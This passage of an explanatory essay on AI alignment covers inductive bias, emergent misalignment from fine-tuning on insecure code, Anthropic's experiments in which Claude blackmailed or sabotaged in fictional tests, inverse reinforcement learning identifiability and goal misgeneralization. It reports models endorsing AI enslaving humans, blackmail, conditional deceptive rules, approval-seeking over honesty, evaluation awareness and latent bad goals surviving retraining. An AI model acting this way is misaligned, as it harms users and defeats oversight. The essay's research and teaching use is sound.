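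So the theorems' conclusion does not hold for real learners, because they favour some patterns over others and the world tends to contain patterns of that kind. This explains why networks learn so many tasks, but it does not guarantee that they will do well after a distribution shift, which Goldblum and colleagues treat as a separate matter.

### Which fitting rules small networks learn

Small networks make it possible to compare the number of fitting rules directly with their probabilities. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) used a network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. The study repeatedly set the network's weights at random and recorded which function resulted. Every function that came up often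 was simple.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained such networks on the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 18 billion billion functions fit the training half perfectly. A function picked at random from these did no better than chance on the test half, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. The trained networks did far better than that when the target function was simple, but did badly when it was very complex.

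Earlier researchers could not easily show that the preference for simplicity caused the success. Mingard and colleagues weakened this preference by choosing a certain kind of network and drawing its initial weights from a wider range. These networks fit the training half just as well but made many more errors on simple targets.

A large number of rival functions is a real threat to a learner whose preference for simplicity is too weak. The number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit (binary digit) of complexity. In an ordinary network, the probability of each function roughly halves with every extra bit, so the two effects cancel and complex functions have no overall advantage. In the altered networks, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the vast number of complex ones.

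The same arithmetic applies to rules that switch from honesty to lying on a set date. Suppose each extra bit in a rule's description halves its probability. Picking one month out of the next 128 takes seven bits, which makes each dated rule 128 times less probable. But there are 128 such rules, so the two factors cancel when their probabilities are added. That leaves only the bits needed for the instruction to switch and start lying. If that took ten bits, all the dated rules together would be about a thousandth as probable as plain honesty.

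Nobody knows how many bits such an instruction would take in a large language model. The condition "until I gain power" doesn't have to specify a date, and a model that already has concepts of power and deception might need few extra bits to represent the rule. Complexity also depends on the language used to describe the rule, so Goodman's point about grue applies here too. But a network's architecture and earlier training determine which rules it learns easily, and researchers can study that by experiment.

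### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The best-known evidence from large models concerns emergent misalignment, which researchers first reported in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the fullest set of experiments. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples was a request for programming help, answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it.

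The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. For instance, it claimed that AI should enslave humans. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

The training examples fit a narrow rule, "put security flaws in code", and a broad one, "harm the user". Counting the functions that fit would not have shown which rule the model would learn. The control experiments were more informative. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had asked for it, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the examples matters, as well as the code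 itself.

Betley and colleagues got a similar result with numbers. They instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue lists of numbers, often with numbers such as 666 and 911. They then trained GPT-4o on the lists without the instruction. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, most often when the questions were formatted like the training examples. Lists from a model without the instruction had almost no such effect. The result therefore depended both on a broad pattern in the data and on how closely the format of the questions resembled that of the training examples. The researchers also confirm that models can learn conditional rules, such as misbehaving only in certain circumstances, so training could produce Arvan's honest-until rule.

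Researchers still disagree about how robust emergent misalignment is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this recovery depended on the length of the responses in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), changing the judge or threshold used to score the same answers also changes the measured rate substantially, and the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The 20% and 50% figures are therefore less certain than the finding that narrow training can have broad effects.

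Those effects are not random, however. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task to see whether the model would reach a different solution. They found no strong case in which it fit the training data equally well and was better aligned elsewhere. They could also use a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. The 100 copies of BERT had shown that accidents of training can decide between rules that fit equally well, but in these experiments much seems to have depended on what the model had already learned.

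### Changing which rule a model learns

If earlier training affects how a model generalizes, developers may be able to change the result by changing the training data. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and reported the work in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios in which it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so in 22% of runs on average.

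The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar scenarios in which an AI behaves well. The researchers collected about 10,000 examples in which the AI declined to act unethically. They then generated new responses in which the AI also explained its decision in terms of ethics and values. Finally, they made a very different set of examples in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice.

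| Training examples | Amount of text | Misaligned runs |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| AI declines, in scenarios like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| AI declines and explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| AI advises a user with a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Every example in the second and third rows agrees with the rule "do not do the unethical thing in scenarios like these", but the results were very different. The advice examples worked as well as 28 times as much text about scenarios like the test, even though the AI giving the advice never had to act on a dilemma of its own. The quality of the responses mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote its advice to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave,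 the rate rose to 19%.

The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. So a model can pass a test by learning a rule that barely applies outside the test.

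Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came mainly from gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training was on ordinary conversations, and in an unfamiliar situation the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned earlier, perhaps from science fiction about dangerous AI. In support of this, the model misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. They also trained models on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards.

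In Bayesian terms, the researchers changed the starting probabilities. This is evidence that something can be done about misaligned functions even though there are infinitely many of them. It is not evidence that Claude is safe in every situation, and Kutasov and colleagues state that they cannot rule out scenarios in which it would take harmful action. The results come from one company's models, mostly smaller ones, and the researchers do not fully understand why their methods work.

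### Simple rules and intended rules

An inductive bias towards simple rules may not favour the rules people want. In CoinRun, "keep moving right" is arguably simpler than "find the coin". In the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the ordinary network most often learned a function that was simpler than the target, so its errors came from too strong a preference for simplicity rather than from learning a more complicated rule.

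*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* states this as a general warning. A problem that has puzzled engineers for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so a simple rule that appears to solve it probably relies on a superficial feature of the training data. The paper proposes using a very small network to detect such shortcuts. If even that network does well on the data, the data may contain a shortcut.

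There is a better argument for expecting misalignment than the infinite number of fitting rules. Acting in line with human values may be a complicated rule, and a simpler one may fit the training data as well. Competence may also carry over to new situations more easily than good values do. If a model makes a mistake in a calculation, its program may crash, which gives it a chance to correct the mistake, but a model that has learned to flatter people gets no such signal from the world.

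Training data can also favour an unintended rule that is more complex than the intended one. Suppose people rate 10,000 yes-or-no answers and approve the wrong answer in 2% of cases, following some pattern that the model can learn. The rule "give the true answer" then has 200 exceptions, which take about 1,400 bits to specify, whereas the rule "give the answer that people will approve" has none. A learner that picks the shortest complete description of the ratings will therefore choose the approval rule, even if that rule takes 1,000 bits more to describe than honesty. With 100,000 such ratings, the exceptions would take about 14,000 bits, so more data would favour the wrong rule more strongly. If the raters corrected their mistakes, both rules would fit every rating, and the learner would choose whichever was simpler for it to represent.

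## When more behavioural evidence can settle a system's goal

An observer may have only a system's behaviour from which to infer its goal. On the in-principle view, no further behavioural evidence could settle which goal the system has. Researchers who try to infer what people or animals want from their behaviour face the same problem, and they have proved theorems about when observing more behaviour helps. Whether it helps depends largely on what the observer already knows about how well the agent pursues its goals.

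### Inferring rewards from actions

In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and a computer looks for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the policy and looks for the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) suggested that a machine could use it to learn a skill by watching an expert, and that scientists could use it to find out what reward a natural system is maximizing.

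In the simplest version, the observer knows every state the agent can be in, what each action leads to and what the agent does in every state. The observer also knows the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. Finally, the observer assumes that the agent's policy $\pi$ is optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn more. For a reward function $R$, this is true exactly when

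$$Q_R(s,\pi(s))\;\ge\;Q_R(s,a)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

where $Q_R(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. In other words, the agent never gains by departing from its policy for one step.

If $R$ is zero everywhere, both sides of the inequality are zero, so it holds for every policy. An agent that gets no reward from any outcome has no reason to prefer one action to another. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls such solutions "just silly", but they satisfy the definition. Many less silly rewards usually fit too, a problem that Ng and Russell call degeneracy. They suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the preference for wide margins comes from the researcher rather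 than the agent's behaviour.

### Watching the same agent in different environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square marked x. Perhaps only x gives it a reward, or perhaps another square, y, gives a smaller reward and the agent goes through y whenever one of the shortest paths to x does. Its behaviour in that maze fits both explanations, but an experimenter can move the walls. If the agent now heads for y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, then y must be rewarding. Suppose the discount factor is 0.8 and the agent stays on the square it reaches. Then the reward at y must be at least $0.8^7$, or about 21%, of the reward at x, because the agent chooses y to save seven steps.

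Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *experimental* because further experiments can remove it. They call the kind that always remains *representational*. For example, an agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states makes the same choices in every environment as one with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The two sets of numbers differ only in their units and starting point, like Fahrenheit and Celsius.

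An experimenter who could build any environment would need relatively few to measure an agent's rewards. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering the agent choices between pairs of states. One environment can contain many such choices, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the best state is 30%, the state's reward lies 30% of the way from worst to best. With 100 states, the experimenter needs seven experiments to find the best state, seven more to find the worst, and another ten to measure all the other rewards to within a thousandth of the range.

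A reward of zero still fits the agent's choices after all 24 experiments, since an indifferent agent might happen to make the same ones. Amin and Singh exclude it by assuming that the agent is not indifferent. This is a modest assumption, because an indifferent agent's choices would have to match one consistent set of preferences by chance across nearly a thousand gambles.

No experimenter can rearrange the world at will, so Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even the best of many attempts to infer these rewards from behaviour in a single maze got at least one square wrong by more than 5.

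Real agents also make mistakes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent that usually takes the best action but sometimes takes worse ones, with probabilities that fall in a known way as the loss increases. If this agent had a reward of zero, it would choose completely at random, so any regular pattern in its choices rules zero out. But even perfect knowledge of its policy in one environment leaves a large family of possible rewards. For any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, the reward

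$$f(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a]$$

produces exactly the observed policy. Here $\lambda$ measures how noisy the agent's choices are, and $s'$ is the state that follows. In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 400 numbers. The policy fixes only 300 of them, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

The remaining ambiguity arises because behaviour in one environment may not show whether an action is rewarded for itself or for what it leads to. A game player that nearly always presses "right" may be rewarded for pressing the button or for reaching the places on the right. In a second environment, where the same button moves the character left, the player would make different moves under the two rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that behaviour in two environments determines the reward up to a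 constant if the environments differ enough in what the actions lead to or in how heavily the agent discounts the future. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition that researchers can check.

The second environment can also show that the agent was not maximizing one fixed reward in the assumed way, if no reward function fits its behaviour in both environments. In practice, the two environments need to differ substantially, because otherwise small errors in estimating the agent's policy produce large errors in the inferred reward.

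### When ambiguity about the reward matters

An observer often doesn't need to know the exact reward function. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022), data are sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that fits them leads to the same result. For example, an observer who wants to predict the best policy doesn't need to distinguish between two reward functions that always have the same optimal actions.

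One family of changes to the reward, called potential shaping, makes no difference to optimal behaviour in any environment. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and someone changes an agent's reward by adding 4.5 when it enters a kitchen, subtracting 0.5 for each further step it spends inside and subtracting 5 when it leaves. After discounting, these changes add up to zero however long the agent stays, so they give it no reason to enter or avoid the kitchen. Each change has the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is 5 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere.

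Other changes to an agent's rewards leave its behaviour the same only until the environment changes. Suppose a jump lands on a ledge half the time and in a pit half the time. One agent gets 10 for the ledge and −10 for the pit, and another gets the reverse. A jump is worth zero on average to both, so both will prefer a safe move worth 1. If the environment then changes so that a jump always reaches the ledge, the first agent will jump and the second will not. No amount of observation before the change could have told them apart.

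Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Wherever actions have different effects in the new environment, rewards that fit unlimited data from the old one can give those actions any value. The theorem covers any data an observer could calculate from the agent's estimates of how good each action is. It assumes that rewards can depend on an action's result, such as landing on the ledge, and not just on the action itself. If the new environment has entirely different states, the inferred reward depends mostly on the learning method's inductive bias.

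Knowing exactly how an agent errs can make its behaviour more informative. Suppose people compare two runs of a system and say which was better. On one common model of human error, they pick the better run 73% of the time if it is better by one unit, and 88% of the time if it is better by two. With enough comparisons, their error rate shows how much better one run is, whereas error-free choices would show only which run is better. But this works only if their errors follow the assumed pattern, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human behaviour rarely fits such models perfectly.

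### When the agent's rationality is also unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann dropped the assumption that the observer knows the agent's planner, which turns its reward into actions. They proved that any reward fits any policy, given a suitable planner, because for any policy one can define a planner that follows it whatever the reward is. A more natural pair of agents raises the same problem, even if this proof looks like a trick.

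Suppose a game offers three outcomes. One agent has the reward function $R$ and always chooses the outcome that maximizes it, while another has the reward function $-R$ and always chooses the outcome that minimizes it.

| Outcome | Reward under $R$ | Reward under $-R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | 10 | −10 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 |
| Fall into the pit | −10 | 10 |

The first agent collects the coin because 10 is the highest number in its column, and the second collects it because −10 is the lowest in its column. They also choose the same longer plans, because reversing the sign of every reward reverses the sign of every total. The two agents therefore behave identically in every possible environment, and moving the walls will never distinguish them. Asking them what they want does not help either, because their answers are also behaviour. If the second agent always chooses the answer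 that earns it the least, it will give the same answers as the first.

Engineers often describe a controller as minimizing a cost, which is the same as maximizing the negative of that cost. The two descriptions of the game player conflict only if the reward function stands for what the agent really wants. That difference would matter to an assistant that tried to help the agent. It should lead the agent to coins if the first description is right, and to pits if the second is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that for any policy such an assistant follows, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. With two buttons, one worth 1 and the other −1, an assistant that doesn't know which is which can lose 2 by always pressing the same one. Choosing at random limits its average loss to 1.

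### Whether simplicity can separate goals from planning

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple rules is not enough for an observer to choose between explanations of an agent, although the same preference helps networks generalize. They consider four descriptions that produce the same policy as the one people would find reasonable.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere |
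| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise |
| The opposite of the reasonable planner | The negative of the reasonable reward |

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Suppose the simplest planner-reward pair that fits a person's behaviour takes a million bits to describe. A program can produce this pair, apply the planner to the reward to get the policy, and then put the policy into one of the forms in the first three rows. If the instructions for the last two steps take 100 bits, each of those three descriptions needs at most 1,000,100 bits. The description in the last row only changes two signs in the reasonable one, so it is about as simple.

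This result depends on the programming language. A language could use the single digit 0 for the reasonable description and require a very long program for every alternative. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as changing a sign are short. Even then, small differences in length could favour one description. If reversing the signs took five extra bits, and each bit halved the prior probability, the original would be 32 times as probable as its negative. But a language that treated minimizing as the basic operation could favour the negative. As with "green" and "grue", each description can be defined from the other in the same way, so we cannot tell from their form alone which is right.

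Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for a stronger conjecture, that the reasonable description is considerably *more* complex than the simplest ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would count against it. A full description of someone's planner would have to include the details of their biases, which are intricate. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about which choices are irrational also vary between cultures, and even with the order in which researchers ask the questions.

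This argument has a gap, because human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it might contain people's actual goals and habits of thought. To support the conjecture, one must show both that the reasonable description is complex and that there is a simpler way to produce the same behaviour. A defender can reply that the reasonable description would be longer because it also lets us calculate how far each choice falls short of the best one, which we cannot easily calculate from the policy alone. The reply is plausible, but it relies on nobody having found a short way to calculate people's biases from their behaviour. The result about $R$ and $-R$ does not depend on the conjecture, and is enough to show that simplicity gives no reliable reason to prefer a goal to its opposite.

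### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their theorem to David Hume's claim that facts alone never imply what ought to be. Yet people regularly infer what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as well as machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because the assumptions concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which rewards are likely.

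One such assumption is that an agent chooses better options more often than worse ones. This excludes the agent that minimizes $-R$, but it can mislead an observer when people's mistakes are systematic. Someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement may care about old age but lack self-control. An observer who treats the person's mistakes as random noise will conclude that they don't care about old age, and will become more confident of this with every month of data.

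A more psychological approach is to build particular weaknesses into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers people's preferences together with biases such as impatience. They also discuss starting with a nearly rational planner and adjusting it to fit systematic errors. Researchers can learn a great deal from data with these methods, but only after deciding which departures from a goal count as errors.

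An observer can exclude all the strange descriptions in the table by assuming that the agent is good at getting what it wants and that its goal is much simpler than the behaviour it explains. The first assumption excludes the negative rewards, which make the agent a failure. The second excludes the reward for following the policy, which the agent earns perfectly but which is about as complex as the policy itself. A reward of zero fails because any other behaviour would have been just as successful, so it doesn't explain what the agent did. These assumptions suit a capable agent with a simple aim, but they could lead the observer to misdescribe a muddled agent or one with complicated values. Observing more behaviour would not show which kind of agent it was.

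### Predicting choices when beliefs are unknown

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI agent is rational and ask what an observer can infer without knowing the agent's beliefs. In their setup, the agent maximizes a known measure of success according to its own model of cause and effect. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it.

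In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1, and affects how well the treatments work. Patients come in five equally common types, but nobody can observe a patient's type. The table shows which treatments work for each type, first under ordinary conditions and then when a second drug fixes blood pressure at level 1. Models A and B are two sets of beliefs the AI might have.

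| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Works ordinarily | Works at level 1, model A | Works at level 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

Under ordinary conditions, the two models make the same predictions, so no amount of data from ordinary patients can show which one an AI has. Treatment 1 works for three types out of five and treatment 0 for two, so an AI with either model will choose treatment 1. The models differ when the second drug fixes everyone's blood pressure at level 1. Model A then gives treatment 1 a success rate of 0.8, against 0.2 for treatment 0, so an AI with model A will keep choosing treatment 1. Model B gives treatment 0 a success rate of 0.8,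 against 0.4 for treatment 1, so an AI with model B will switch to treatment 0.

The ordinary data still limit the possibilities. The drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. Among them, treatment 1 succeeds with one more type than treatment 0, which adds 0.2 to its lead across the whole population. The other three types make up 0.6 of the population, and the AI could expect any outcome for them. Its estimate of treatment 1's lead must therefore be between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes negative and positive values, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

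Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action. When the AI has no other information about the patient, an observer can rule out an action if some alternative would still do better overall even if, in every case the intervention changes, the alternative failed and the action succeeded. Suppose the second drug affected only 10% of patients, and the other 90% contributed 20 percentage points more to treatment 1's overall success rate than to treatment 0's. Treatment 1 would then be at least 10 points ahead overall, so the AI would not choose treatment 0. If no alternative passes this test, there are always two models that fit everything the observer has seen but disagree about which action is better.

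Observing the AI in more environments can narrow the range further. But if the observer and the AI know that something about blood pressure will change but not how, no earlier behaviour can rule out any decision. Knowing the new distribution of blood pressure may help, though it was not enough to exclude either treatment in a version of the example with older patients.

Weaker assumptions about the AI also work, but they give a wider range. If its beliefs about the ordinary environment can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation, its estimate of treatment 1's lead can be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.88. Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues a hidden substitute for the patient's recovery, as in goal misgeneralization. If the substitute goal is met in at least 90% of the cases where patients recover, the estimate must lie between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about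 how the substitute relates to recovery, the data don't narrow the range at all, and it runs from −1 to 1. So observers can predict some of an AI's choices without knowing its exact goal, but they need some evidence of how that goal relates to the one they can measure.

### What complete behaviour leaves open

Each of these theorems leaves something different open if we imagine a complete record of the agent's behaviour.

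| Unknown | Assumed | Still open after complete behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Known rationality, and an agent that adapts to each environment | Units, a constant and other differences that never affect a choice |
| Beliefs about causes | Known measure of success and a competent agent | Beliefs that never affect a choice |
| Reward and rationality | Nothing | Almost everything about the reward |

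The maze, the jump and the two medical models all involve OOD risk. In each case, the observer is unsure what the agent will do in an environment nobody has tried, and a complete record of the agent's behaviour would include the answer. The statistical view describes these problems correctly, and the theorems add exact conditions for when the available evidence is enough.

Some beliefs would remain uncertain even then. Suppose the medical AI knows that treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. It might believe that treatment 1 works for everyone treatment 0 would have helped, and for others too. Or it might believe that the two treatments help entirely different people, so giving everyone treatment 1 harms the 40% who needed treatment 0. If the AI cares only about the average success rate and cannot tell the patients apart, it will choose treatment 1 in both cases. Bellot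 and colleagues find that behaviour narrows down what an AI believes about the harm it causes, but doesn't determine it.

The theorems about several environments in the first row of the table also assume that the agent works out a new best policy for each environment, which trained networks may not do. A person who learns that two buttons have been swapped can work out a new policy. But suppose a network with fixed weights sees only the current screen, and someone swaps the buttons without changing the picture. The network will press the same button as before, whether it has a reflex for pressing "right" or a plan for reaching the right-hand end. Its complete behaviour is a list with one move for each screen, and both explanations could fit the whole list. Language models can give more informative evidence, because their complete behaviour includes responses to prompts that describe the change.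 Evaluation awareness complicates such experiments, since a model may respond differently to an imagined change than to a real one.

When both reward and rationality are unknown, the in-principle view is right about behaviour. No further behaviour could distinguish the agent that maximizes $R$ from the one that minimizes $-R$, because the two never act differently. For the same reason, this is not OOD risk. Evidence from inside the agent might still help. The researcher Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that it would not, unless it came with a function that turns a snapshot of the brain into a list of beliefs, preferences and biases. Someone would have to justify that function, either with evidence about how the parts of a brain produce decisions or with a further assumption about what counts as a preference.

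## Whether goals that predict the same behaviour differ in any way that matters

Someone who holds the statistical view can argue that the difference between maximizing $R$ and minimizing $-R$ doesn't matter, because agents with these goals never act differently. On this view, if two hypotheses about a system's goal predict different outputs for some input, doubt about which is true is doubt about what the system will do on an untested input, which is OOD risk. If they predict the same output for every input, the system will do the same amount of good or harm whichever is true, so the choice between them cannot affect safety.

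This dilemma is the best argument for the statistical view, and versions of it are common in AI safety. Some researchers define alignment by observable behaviour alone, because nobody can observe a system's "true" goal and a wrong goal matters only if it leads to bad actions. They ask whether good behaviour will carry over to new situations, including those without human supervision. Similarly, others say that if an AI system learned an alien version of a human concept, such as approval, this would be one more way for it to generalize badly.

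### Goals that predict different behaviour

Researchers who study goal misgeneralization accept that it is a kind of OOD risk. *Goal Misgeneralization* calls it "a specific form of robustness failure". The objection to the dilemma is that the label "OOD" leaves out how competently the system acts, and therefore also the pattern that connects its failures.

Ngo and colleagues describe an agent that learned to open boxes with keys. In changed levels, it skilfully collected many keys, although most were no longer useful. A merely confused agent would have failed in all sorts of ways, but if we know that this one pursues keys, we can predict how it will fail in new levels. Langosco and colleagues add that an incompetent agent only causes accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations. According to Ngo and colleagues, measures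 that usually improve generalization may therefore do nothing about a wrong goal or make matters worse.

An average failure rate can hide whether failures would be independent or happen together. Suppose a system will face 1,000 new situations, and its testers give it a 1% chance of failing in each. They might expect independent random faults. Or they might think there is a 1% chance that the system has a wrong goal, which would make it and any copy fail every time, and a 99% chance that it will never fail.

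| | Random faults | Possible wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance that the next situation brings a failure, after one failure | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that the system and a backup copy fail together in a given situation | 0.01% | 1% |

Random faults and a shared goal produce the same average here, but they call for different precautions. A backup copy is a good defence against random faults but useless against a goal that every copy shares. Testers learn almost nothing new from a single failure if the faults are random, but they should withdraw the system after one if the copies share the goal.

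Statistics can handle all of this. Testers can assign probabilities to whole patterns of behaviour instead of to each situation separately, and they can count a disaster as a greater loss than a minor error. But the error bounds of OOD theory mostly concern averages, so someone who uses them still has to add a hypothesis about which failures occur together, and a goal is a compact hypothesis of that kind.

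Whether it is a *good* hypothesis depends on how systems fail. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance). They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times. If the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, the error is bias, and if its answers vary, the error is variance. They call the share of a model's error that comes from variance its "error-incoherence".

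On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but that does not fully explain the rise. When Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were more incoherent but about equally accurate. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were equally or more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

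This is evidence for the statistician, who can say that talk of goals imposes a pattern on what is often just noise. But the study's frontier models date from 2025, and variance can account for a rising share of errors while systems become much safer or much more dangerous, depending on the total error rate. If errors fall from 20% to 8% and the share from variance rises from a half to three quarters, consistent errors fall from 10% to 2%, but the remaining 2% could still be the errors that matter.

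The measure also treats each question separately, whereas a goal is supposed to connect a model's answers to many questions. A model could give a hundred consistent wrong answers for a hundred unrelated reasons. A model could also pursue one wrong goal by a different method each time, and it would look incoherent to anyone who scored the methods instead of the result.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found examples of goal misgeneralization in demonstrations but none in deployed systems, and warned that such cases are often hard to distinguish from failures of capability. So this half of the dilemma stands. A difference in behaviour is OOD risk, and a hypothesis about goals is worth adding to the statistics when the failures show a pattern of competent behaviour. Researchers have to check case by case whether they do.

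### Retraining and other changes to the system

The other half of the dilemma concerns goals that predict the same complete behaviour. Complete behaviour is defined for fixed weights, but developers often change a system's weights. They retrain models, sometimes merge two models by averaging their weights, and give models new tools, which may require further training. Two systems that now behave identically may respond differently to the same change.

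Suppose two programs compute the absolute value of a number. One stores a single multiplier, 1, and applies it to the size of every number. The other stores separate multipliers for positive and negative numbers, both equal to 1. The programs give the same output for every input. Someone then retrains both on positive numbers only, until the output for 2 is 0.5. In the program with one multiplier, the multiplier falls to 0.25, so the output for −2 also becomes 0.5. The program with two multipliers still outputs 2 for −2.

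*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull but have very different internal workings. Each network takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows its complete behaviour. One network came from Picbreeder, a system in which people breed images by selecting the ones they like. The researchers trained the other by conventional methods to reproduce the Picbreeder skull. Changing one particular weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opened the skull's mouth, while changing weights in the other tended to garble the picture.

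Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, then retrained networks of both kinds on only one region of the picture, moving in small steps towards an open mouth and back, and repeated the cycle 30 times. The Picbreeder network kept the rest of the face intact, while the conventionally trained network's face got steadily worse, even though each cycle ended by training it on the original picture. They also added spare neurons to Picbreeder networks without changing the pictures. The more neurons they added, the more the networks forgot during later retraining.

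The advantage depended on the kind of change. Both types of network deteriorated badly when the new picture had an X painted across one side of the skull. An observer would therefore need to know about the planned retraining as well as the network's internal organization.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. But when they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A fresh network trained to copy the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the hidden skills were multiplication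 and division.

Lee and colleagues compared outputs on samples of text, so the models may have differed on other prompts. They also studied skills, not goals. Still, we can easily imagine two models with the same outputs, where one never had a bad goal and the other had one that training stopped it from pursuing. In this example, a little more training would make the second model pursue that goal again.

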